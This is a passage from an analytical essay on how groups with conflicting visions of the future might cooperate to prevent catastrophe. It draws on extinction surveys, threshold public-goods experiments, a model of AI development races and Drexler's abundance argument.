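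Tomasik applies the rule to space, arguing that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept other people's ambition to settle it, and that the would-be settlers should work harder to reduce the suffering settlement would bring. This is roughly the package in the numerical example, with each side accepting something it wouldn't have chosen alone. He also asks the would-be settlers to focus on making settlement more humane and better governed rather than more likely. Whether the would-be settlers would agree depends on how the two sides bargain.

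### How the public judges extinction

The four stakeholders have worked out their views in more detail than most people do. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examines how ordinary people judge human extinction. In its first survey, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

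The main experiments used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then had to say which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Participants who chose the second difference thought extinction uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. The researchers randomly gave some participants altered versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of people, another was about sterility instead of death, a third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

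The table gives the percentage of those participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The Oxford students and the people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause received only the plain and happy-future versions.

| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
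| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the general public, every altered version raised the figure significantly except the sterility version in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would come afterwards. The public and existential risk specialists both fear extinction, but the public seems to fear it mainly because of the mass death, while the specialists fear losing the future.

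The large effect of the happy future matters for cooperation because it suggests that people's fear of extinction depends on what they expect humanity to become. The researchers chose a future that nearly everyone would welcome. A future that some participants hated, such as one where AI systems make all the decisions, might have had the opposite effect. The researchers put the question about differences only to people who had ranked the death of everyone as worst. In the plain version, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students had given some other ranking. Some may have misread the question, but others may have doubted that extinction is worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors to suffer.

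*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the broad pattern isn't only Western. It reports surveys of Americans in 2022 and 2024 and of Chinese people in 2023. In each survey, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest, more than a fifth, said it would be neither. The samples were small (185, 251 and 143 people) and came from online panels, so they are a rough guide to the two populations.

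The same researchers found that people can call extinction bad without making its prevention a priority. The Americans in the 2024 survey ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Among Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a risk to a single city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for making extinction prevention the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against other issues.

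### A case for prevention without the far future

If most people fear extinction mainly as mass death, the argument for preventing it shouldn't have to rely on the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it doesn't have to. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American government agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

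The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

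Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better detection of new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

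The figure of 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 and saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures would have to reduce the risk by nearly 0.08 points to be worth the cost to Americans alive now, so the 0.1 figure leaves little room for error. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, and with more typical values for a life and for discounting, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

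By this argument, preservationists, successionists and people with no vision of the future all have the same reason to act, because none of them wants to die in a pandemic. Suffering-focused people share that reason, but preventing these catastrophes also makes civilisation more likely to survive and spread, which is bad according to the strictest version of their view.

Agreement also has limits. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy that required extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. They think governments should pay for things that mainly benefit the far future, such as refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, only as far as present citizens are willing to pay. The suffering-focused stakeholder may be even less willing, because a refuge makes survival more likely without making the future any better.

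### Whose suffering counts

All four stakeholders ranked vast suffering last, but only because the example assumed that many of the victims were human. Suppose instead that people flourish and govern themselves for a million years while trillions of animals or digital minds suffer out of sight. The happiness maximiser and the suffering-focused stakeholder would still rank this future last if the suffering were bad enough, but the preservationist might rank it close to the top.

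Farmed animals show how this can happen without anyone approving of cruelty. Many people who would never hurt a dog buy meat from pigs and chickens that spent their lives in crowded sheds. Baumann hopes technology will resolve some of these conflicts, since meat grown from cells would let people keep their diets without harming animals. That would remove a source of suffering, but it would not settle whether animals matter, and people would face the same question again when mistreating another kind of being became profitable.

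Wild animals raise a different problem, because nobody intends their suffering. Most die young, from hunger, disease or predators. A preservationist who loves nature might welcome forests on other planets, whereas someone who counts every animal's pain might see an s-risk. Wild animals also complicate the ranking of extinction, because they would go on suffering if humans died out, with nobody left to help them. A suffering-focused stakeholder who expected people to help one day would therefore have a reason to want humanity to survive. The zebra version of the extinction experiment suggests that few people think about animals this way. Participants cared less about the zebras that died and more about whether the species survived.

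Disagreements about digital minds may be about facts as well as values. Baumann reports that even longtermists disagree about whether nonbiological beings will be sentient. A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. If people wrongly assume that AI systems can't suffer, companies might create misery on an enormous scale without knowing it. Humanity might also hand the future to machines that feel nothing, in the mistaken belief that they are sentient.

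The preservationist could therefore sign a pledge against mass suffering and sincerely believe they were keeping it while running data centres full of minds that the successionist thought were in agony.

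## When a shared fear leads to joint action

The second premise is that a shared fear gives every stakeholder enough reason to help prevent the worst outcomes. Whether this is true depends largely on what a stakeholder gains by doing nothing while the others act.

Suppose two farmers own neighbouring fields behind the same dyke. If each sandbag keeps a little water out of both fields, but saves the farmer who lays it less than it costs him, the farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will leave the work to the other. Now suppose that the dyke holds only if each farmer repairs his own half, and that a flood would ruin them both. A farmer who expects his neighbour to do the repairs has good reason to do his own, since otherwise he loses the farm, but if he expects his neighbour to do nothing, his work would be wasted. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do its part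 provided the other does.

Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The first version of the dyke example has one equilibrium, in which neither farmer works. The second has two equilibria, and both farmers prefer the one in which both work, so they only need to assure each other that they will turn up.

The economist Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to global warming. His paper *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) considers countries that know exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster. If the disaster would be far worse than the cost of avoiding it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which the threat of disaster gives each country a reason to keep an agreement as long as the others do.

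### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to avoid a loss that threatened all of them. Each group had six players with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, half of what the group started with, the players kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, they lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

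With a 90% risk of loss, players who all pay €20 keep €20 each, whereas players who all pay nothing can expect only €4. At 50% the two choices are equally good, and at 10% paying nothing is clearly better. So only the 90% version gave the players a strong reason to pay, and even then only half of the ten groups reached the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that most failing groups missed the target narrowly, which is the worst result because the players pay and then probably lose what is left. In their computer simulations, the most successful players at high risk paid their fair share as late as possible. A party that has contributed nothing so far may therefore still intend to contribute.

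Barrett argues that the groups failed because their members didn't communicate. If the six players could sign a treaty to pay €20 each, he says, nobody would want to leave it. If one player withdrew, the other five could pay €84 between them, and the sixth would then do no worse by supplying the missing €36 than by risking everything. That player would end up with €4 instead of €20. But the lack of communication can't be the whole explanation, because other groups have succeeded in the 90% version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) describes a run with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. Every group reached the target, including those whose members started with unequal sums, although in those groups the poorest players gave 71% of their money and the richest 47%.

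### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In these games the players knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

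If everyone buys 15 chips, each student spends €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. The loss happens either in full or not at all, so a student who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each causes all of it and finishes with €22.75, which is €9.75 less than if they had bought 15 too.

In another version, a computerised wheel picked a random threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip raises the chance of safety by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student (1% of €15). Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group should buy 200 chips, but each student would rather others bought them, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

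When students knew the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single student bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, all ten groups suffered the loss. One had reduced the chance of it to 93%, and the other nine had left it at 100%. These students had promised more than those who knew the threshold. On average, their groups proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Many students bought only the ten cheap chips, so fear led them to take the cheap precautions but not the expensive ones.

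Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not do the same harm. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 and the threshold was 150, all ten groups succeeded. People can apparently act together without knowing how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know what would set it off.

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip returns 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds its €1 price only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with five ranges and ten groups for each.

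| Threshold (chips) | Does the theory predict success? | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. Each row has only ten groups, but cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between the 10-chip and 20-chip ranges.

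### Early warnings

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world gets closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, modelled this in a game with 240 players in groups of six. Each player had $40 and ten rounds in which to pay, and would lose 90% of their remaining money if the group paid less than the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning before the sixth round that narrowed the range.

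| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | 38% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments, from an average of about $101 per group to $124. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42% to 61%, but with so few groups this could be due to luck. Groups that received the narrow warning could have been certain of avoiding the loss if each player had paid $22. Most groups aimed for about $20 per player, which leaves an even chance of the loss, and only a fifth of the groups paid enough to be certain.

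People may also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), with 750 adults recruited online, in groups of five with 40 tokens each. When the groups knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what they had, all of them reached it. When they knew that it was 150 tokens, only 64% did. At the higher threshold, a player who paid a fair share would keep 10 tokens, compared with 4 if they paid nothing and the group failed. The safe outcome was therefore still better for everyone, but by less than at the lower threshold.

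Other groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was really between 145 and 155. They paid much more after this precise warning, but by then many had too much left to pay, and only 36% reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150, and the difference is too small to mean much.

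### From students to states

Students in these experiments might lose only €15, but the small sums may matter less than they seem to for drawing lessons about governments. The theory's predictions depend on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it and on how wide the uncertainty is. Nobody knows the right values for the real world, however. Hurlstone and colleagues call it extremely difficult to match their numbers to the climate, and the same must be true of AI, where nobody can say how capable a system would have to be, or how careless its developers, before disaster followed. The share of groups that succeeded therefore can't be used to forecast how often states would succeed. The experiments are better evidence about what makes cooperation easier or harder, since the researchers changed one thing at a time and saw behaviour change.

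In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then made pledges that, according to Barrett and Dannenberg, virtually guaranteed they would miss that target. That fits the behaviour of the students who didn't know the threshold, though governments also had other reasons to pledge too little, such as voters who didn't want to pay petrol taxes.

Unlike the students, states can negotiate for years and punish those that don't take part, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries outside it. But states can also want different things, a problem the experiments left out. Every student wanted to go home with more money, and none would have been horrified by what another player meant to do with the winnings.

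### Adding different ideals

Suppose that two parties can each race to build transformative AI or hold back, and that whoever builds it first will shape the future. If both hold back, they negotiate a future that is a compromise between their ideals. From one party's point of view, its own ideal scores 1, a catastrophe scores 0 and the negotiated future scores c, which lies somewhere between. Let r be the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe. If the rival holds back, then:

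- holding back is worth c
- racing is worth (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0 = 1 − r

Holding back is the better reply only if r is greater than 1 − c. A party that values the negotiated future at 0.6 will hold back only if the risk is above 40%. At 0.95, any risk above 5% is enough. The first game Milinski and colleagues ran has the same structure. A player who pays a fair share keeps half their money, so c is 0.5, and paying is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%.

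The calculation assumes that a party racing alone is sure to win and gets its whole ideal unless there is a catastrophe. If victory would bring only 0.8 of the ideal, because the losers resist or the winner makes mistakes, a party with a c of 0.6 should hold back at any risk above 25%. The calculation also assumes that holding back removes all risk. If a 3% risk remained, the party with a c of 0.95 should hold back only if the risk from racing were above about 8%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the party cares only about average outcomes, knows r, and trusts the rival to keep the bargain.

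A further assumption is that both parties consider the catastrophe worse than either the compromise or the rival's victory. That isn't true of extinction for the strictest suffering-focused stakeholder, who ranks it as tied for the best outcome.

Whether a party should race if its rival does depends on the risks, its chance of winning and how much it values the rival's ideal. Suppose the risk is 30% if one party races alone and 50% if both race, and that each is equally likely to win if both race. Suppose also that each party values the other's ideal at 0.2. The table gives the value of each choice to the party making it.

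| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | c | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Race | 0.7 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 |

If c is 0.6, each party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 0.30, when they could both have had 0.60, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 0.95, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so they are in a coordination game. The parties are equally afraid in both cases, since the risks are the same and catastrophe scores 0 in each. The cases differ only in how much the parties like the compromise. Even at 0.95, a party that expects its rival to race should race too, so parties that agree holding back is better still need to trust each other.

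### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the table, each party takes or avoids a fixed risk, but real developers can also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by being reckless when μ is small.

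A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the example above, where each party valued the other's ideal at 0.2, the enmity was 0.8. The human preservationist's enmity towards the successionist is 1, because the preservationist ranks replacement by flourishing AI no higher than extinction. The successionist's enmity towards the preservationist is lower, because the successionist prefers a modest human future to extinction without successors. The model leaves out this difference by giving all teams the same enmity.

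When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each team chooses safety level s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. To see why, suppose all n teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the AI is also ε less likely to work in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula for s. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster, 1 − s, is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

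Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
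| μ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and in most of these cases makes it much safer. All the teams give disaster the same score of 0, so the difference comes entirely from how much they mind losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

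The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk.

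This is compatible with the threshold experiments, in which knowing more helped, because the students learned where the danger was, whereas the teams learn how close their rivals are. Publishing research on what makes AI dangerous could therefore make a race safer, while publishing how far each developer has got could make developers more reckless. However, Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy about progress makes trust and agreement harder.

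The model leaves out a good deal. Its teams can't stop, negotiate or check on each other, and they know exactly how much risk they add with each precaution they drop. So the model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger than for estimating how great the danger is.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

In the threshold experiments, everyone in a group knew the same odds, and the Magdeburg students could watch the wheel spin. Rival AI developers have to estimate the risk for themselves, and their estimates can differ widely. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI covers the next hundred years rather than the risk from a single developer racing alone. If both sides nevertheless accepted it as r, each would want to hold back, provided the other did, for any compromise they valued above 0.9. A rival who put the risk at 1% would accept the same compromise only if they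 valued it above 0.99.

Disagreement about the risk does the most harm when there are many developers. Suppose five developers all value the negotiated future at 0.9, so each will hold back only if it thinks the risk is above 10%. If their estimates are 2%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 50%, the average is 21%, and three of the five would hold back if the others did. The first two would race anyway. The other three might then join in, even though they still thought the race was dangerous, because they would rather win it than lose it. Whether anyone starts a race therefore depends on the lowest estimate, which may well be the least accurate.

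Developers may also disagree about whose racing is dangerous. A company that trusts its own engineers might put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if it builds the AI and at 30% if its rival does. If the rival believes the reverse, both can sincerely fear a catastrophe and conclude that the responsible thing is to build the AI first. Independent tests of both companies' systems might bring their estimates closer together, and a serious accident might persuade one of them to pause, but neither would necessarily be enough to stop the race. A company that still put the risk of its own racing at 3% would hold back only for a negotiated future that it valued at more than 97% of its ideal.

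## How abundance could align rival goals

Anything that makes a compromise more valuable to rival developers gives them more reason to hold back from a race. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could make compromise more valuable by multiplying the resources there are to share. If everyone could have a thousand times as much, a fair share would be worth almost as much as the largest share and would be much safer to pursue. Drexler calls futures in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia". He set out the argument more fully in a 2024 essay with the same title as the talk.

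### Two actors and a growing total

Suppose two actors each hold 0.5 out of a total of 1. If the total can't change, whatever one gains the other loses, which economists call a zero-sum game. If the total grows to 1.5, they could split it evenly and have 0.75 each. But one of them might try to take 90%, which would give it 1.35 and leave its rival with 0.15, less than a third of what the rival had before. If the total grows to 1,000, an even split gives each of them 500, and a rival left with only 10% still has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

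Drexler's essay measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. For an actor who starts with 0.5, ending with q is worth ln(q/0.5), or 0 if nothing changes. Suppose that trying to take 90% has a probability p of starting a conflict that puts both actors back where they began, and otherwise succeeds. The attempt is then worth (1 − p) times the value of a 90% share. The last column of the table gives the value of p above which an even split is better. The linear rows are for an actor who values resources in proportion to their amount, without limit.

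| Total and type of actor | Even split | 90% share | Break-even chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000, logarithmic | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |
| 1.5, linear | 0.25 | 0.85 | 71% |
| 1,000, linear | 499.5 | 899.5 | 44% |

With a modest expansion, the logarithmic actor gains from grabbing unless conflict is more likely than not. With a thousandfold expansion, an 8% chance of conflict is enough to deter this actor. A linear actor, such as the happiness maximiser, is much harder to deter, because the break-even chance of conflict stays above 44% however large the total becomes.

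A developer who puts the risk of racing at 3% would still try for the 90% share, because 3% is below the 8% break-even. On the logarithmic scale, the total would have to grow about 180 million times before the break-even fell that low. A conflict that left both sides poorer than they started would deter racing more. If each ended up with a tenth of its original holdings, the logarithmic actor's break-even would be about 18% for the small expansion and 6% for the large one. The linear actor's break-even for the large expansion would still be 44%, because losing the little it started with hardly matters next to the 900 it hopes to win.

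Drexler adds that "greed brings risk" because the more one party tries to take, the more reason the others have to resist. He concludes that, given this risk, an actor does best by aiming for something that looks reasonably fair to everyone else. He doesn't estimate how likely the others would be to resist, or to succeed against a party with much better AI.

The argument also works only if the expansion is fast. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of world economic growth, output takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. No government has ever had to decide how to divide a thousandfold increase that it expected to see.

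### The gap that abundance doesn't close

The difference between the even split and the 90% share is 0.59 in both logarithmic rows, because a 90% share is 1.8 times an even one whatever the total, and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. Abundance therefore doesn't make the larger share less tempting. It deters conflict only because people would lose much more if a conflict returned everyone to the start.

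Much therefore depends on what a conflict would destroy. If the new wealth instead survives and the loser ends up with the 10% share, the break-even chance of losing is 27%, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Drexler's argument works much better for a war that could wreck both sides than for a bloodless coup or a corporate takeover, after which the AI systems and factories would keep working for whoever won.

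Drexler answers the problem of the constant gap in a footnote. He imagines someone living on $100,000 a year. In one scenario, they may keep that income or double it to $200,000. In the other, they are sure of at least $100 million and may get $200 million. The two doublings are equal on the logarithmic scale, but most people would work much harder for the first. Drexler infers that the value of a gain depends on how much a person has when they consider it. From today's position, 500 and 900 both look like fabulous wealth, so the difference between them should count for less than the 0.59 it gets on the logarithmic scale.

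The example is convincing about what people want to spend on themselves, but it doesn't require values to change with a person's position. A fixed scale would explain it equally well if extra resources lost value faster than on a logarithmic scale. For instance, if holding q were worth 1 − 0.5/q, the break-even would be 47% for the small expansion and only 0.04% for the large one. It is harder to say whether governments and movements resemble the person in the footnote, since an army can always use more drones, while someone with $100 million may have run out of things to buy.

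If Drexler is right that perspective matters, the parties also have to decide before the wealth arrives. He says that his argument concerns "a single-step decision" and that a series of small ones is different. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Actors who reconsidered at each doubling, comparing the next division only with what they already had, would face a break-even of 46% every time. Once each had 500, they would be back in a zero-sum game. So the parties would have to agree on a division in advance and keep to it after they had grown used to being rich.

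### Satisfied wants, safe neighbours and early warning

Some wants can be satisfied with fewer resources than the logarithmic scale implies, and Drexler thinks this favours cooperation. The human preservationist might need little more than the Earth and a guarantee that nobody will interfere with it. Drexler also expects more of what people value to be non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A thousand countries could use the same vaccine design without having any reason to fight over it.

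His third condition is about security. In the thousandfold division, the actor with 10% becomes 200 times richer, but it goes from having as much as its rival to having a ninth as much. It might reasonably fight for an even split for its own safety. States already face a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive weapons look aggressive to the other and both keep arming. Drexler thinks advanced technology could provide a way out, through systems that protect their owners without threatening anybody else. In the essay he also claims that a poorer actor can be secure beside a much richer one, but he defers the argument for this. Without that argument, a party could accept that a deal would make it rich and still refuse because it would be weak.

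The parties must also understand this in time to act on it. In 2018, Drexler complained that there was no overlap between the technologies governments found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed starting with milder assumptions that officials would take seriously, such as very cheap solar power and widespread automation. Researchers and former officials could then draft agreements in informal talks, known as track two diplomacy, and have them ready when AI began to change the world visibly. By then, he suggested, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. He hoped for policies acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Drexler has since developed this into advice on how governments should prepare for AI, but the 2018 plan already assumes that they will have enough time to change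 course after the "hard shove" from reality.

### Status, power and envy

More resources can't provide more of everything. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, considers a world where people could turn a mountain into candy at will. Even there, only one person could come first in a contest. First place is what economists call a positional good, because its value depends on ranking above others. Other goods are positional because their value depends on having more than others.

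Grabbing becomes much more attractive when an actor cares about its position relative to its rival. Suppose an actor cares as much about the ratio between its holdings and its rival's as about its own holdings, both on a logarithmic scale. Taking 90% makes it nine times richer than its rival, which adds 2.20 to the value of grabbing and nothing to the value of an even split. With a total of 1,000, the break-even risk of failure rises from 8% to 29%. An actor that cared only about the ratio would gain nothing from an even split and would try to grab at any risk short of certain failure.

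Drexler replies that abundance could end poverty while leaving everyone's rank as it is. In his example, which he told his audience was serious, billionaires would build starships and the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This might reassure people already at the top, but it offers much less to a rising power that wants to overtake its rival, or to poor people who object to the ranking itself.

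Power over other people is harder still, and Drexler concedes that it "remains problematic". A ruler who wants obedience won't accept goods as a substitute, and any control he gains, his subjects lose. Rival ideals can cause similar trouble. The actors in the model care only about what they hold themselves, but the suffering-focused stakeholder may care much more about what the other side does with its share. A careless rival with 500 times as many resources as the whole world had before can cause far more suffering, so an even split of abundance might be worse by that stakeholder's standards than no growth at all.

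Envy or a sense of unfairness can prevent a deal even when nobody wants power, as when players in the ultimatum game refuse a very unequal split. Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter from a book on cooperation between people with different goals, recommends letting people belong to many overlapping communities. In its example, Bob may not mind that Alice owns a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, if his wildlife club admires him for saving a platypus. This is a sensible solution for Bob, but two states that each want to be the world's leading military power have no other community in which to seek that status.

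### A guaranteed minimum

Drexler tries to show that self-interested rivals would choose to share. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, instead ask which policies people with different values should all favour more strongly if superintelligence were coming. They call this a vector field approach. Just as a wind map has an arrow at each point, they consider which way the prospect of superintelligence should move people from each starting view, such as their current view about equality. They exclude changes that would be self-defeating if everyone made them. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to harm the other, neither would want a general policy of attacking more.

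Some of their recommendations concern how much there is to share. They call an outcome inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one (a Pareto improvement), and they want policies that avoid AI disasters, reckless races and wasted opportunities. Other recommendations concern how to divide what there is, and abundance matters here because a rich society can give a lot while giving up only a small share of its output. To give 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each with 5% of world output, the economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, depending on how one measures it, which is about six doublings. A very rich state might give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter much more than whether it gave 10% or 1%.

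Bostrom and colleagues call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Their example is a planner who cares mainly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, this planner allows factory farming. If the society becomes rich enough, the planner's slight concern for animals is enough reason to end it, whereas a planner who cared nothing for animals would allow it however rich the society became.

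The minimum this guarantees is much lower than Drexler's fair share. In his model, 0.1% of a total of 1,000 is 1, which is twice what an actor started with, but its rival would have 999. A dominant party could give that up without noticing, and might do so out of slight kindness even if it didn't fear conflict. But the weaker party would depend on that kindness unless it had secured a promise while it still had some bargaining power.

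Bostrom and colleagues give other reasons for sharing that don't depend on kindness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear the risk of its going wrong, so in fairness she should also get some of the benefit. And since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, most people should want insurance against losing out. In Drexler's model, an equal chance of getting 90% or 10% of 1,000 is worth 6.40 to a logarithmic actor, less than the 6.91 of a guaranteed even split. The same holds for power, because most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. The case for insurance weakens as the winner becomes easier to predict. A company that believes it is well ahead has little use for insurance, and a linear actor has none, since the gamble and the even split are both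 worth 500 on average.

Cheap generosity is also limited to values that others have little objection to apart from the cost. Many people would gladly pay for clean water or a nature reserve if it took a millionth of their income. But the preservationist would oppose the successionist's artificial heirs even if they were free.

### Many small deals

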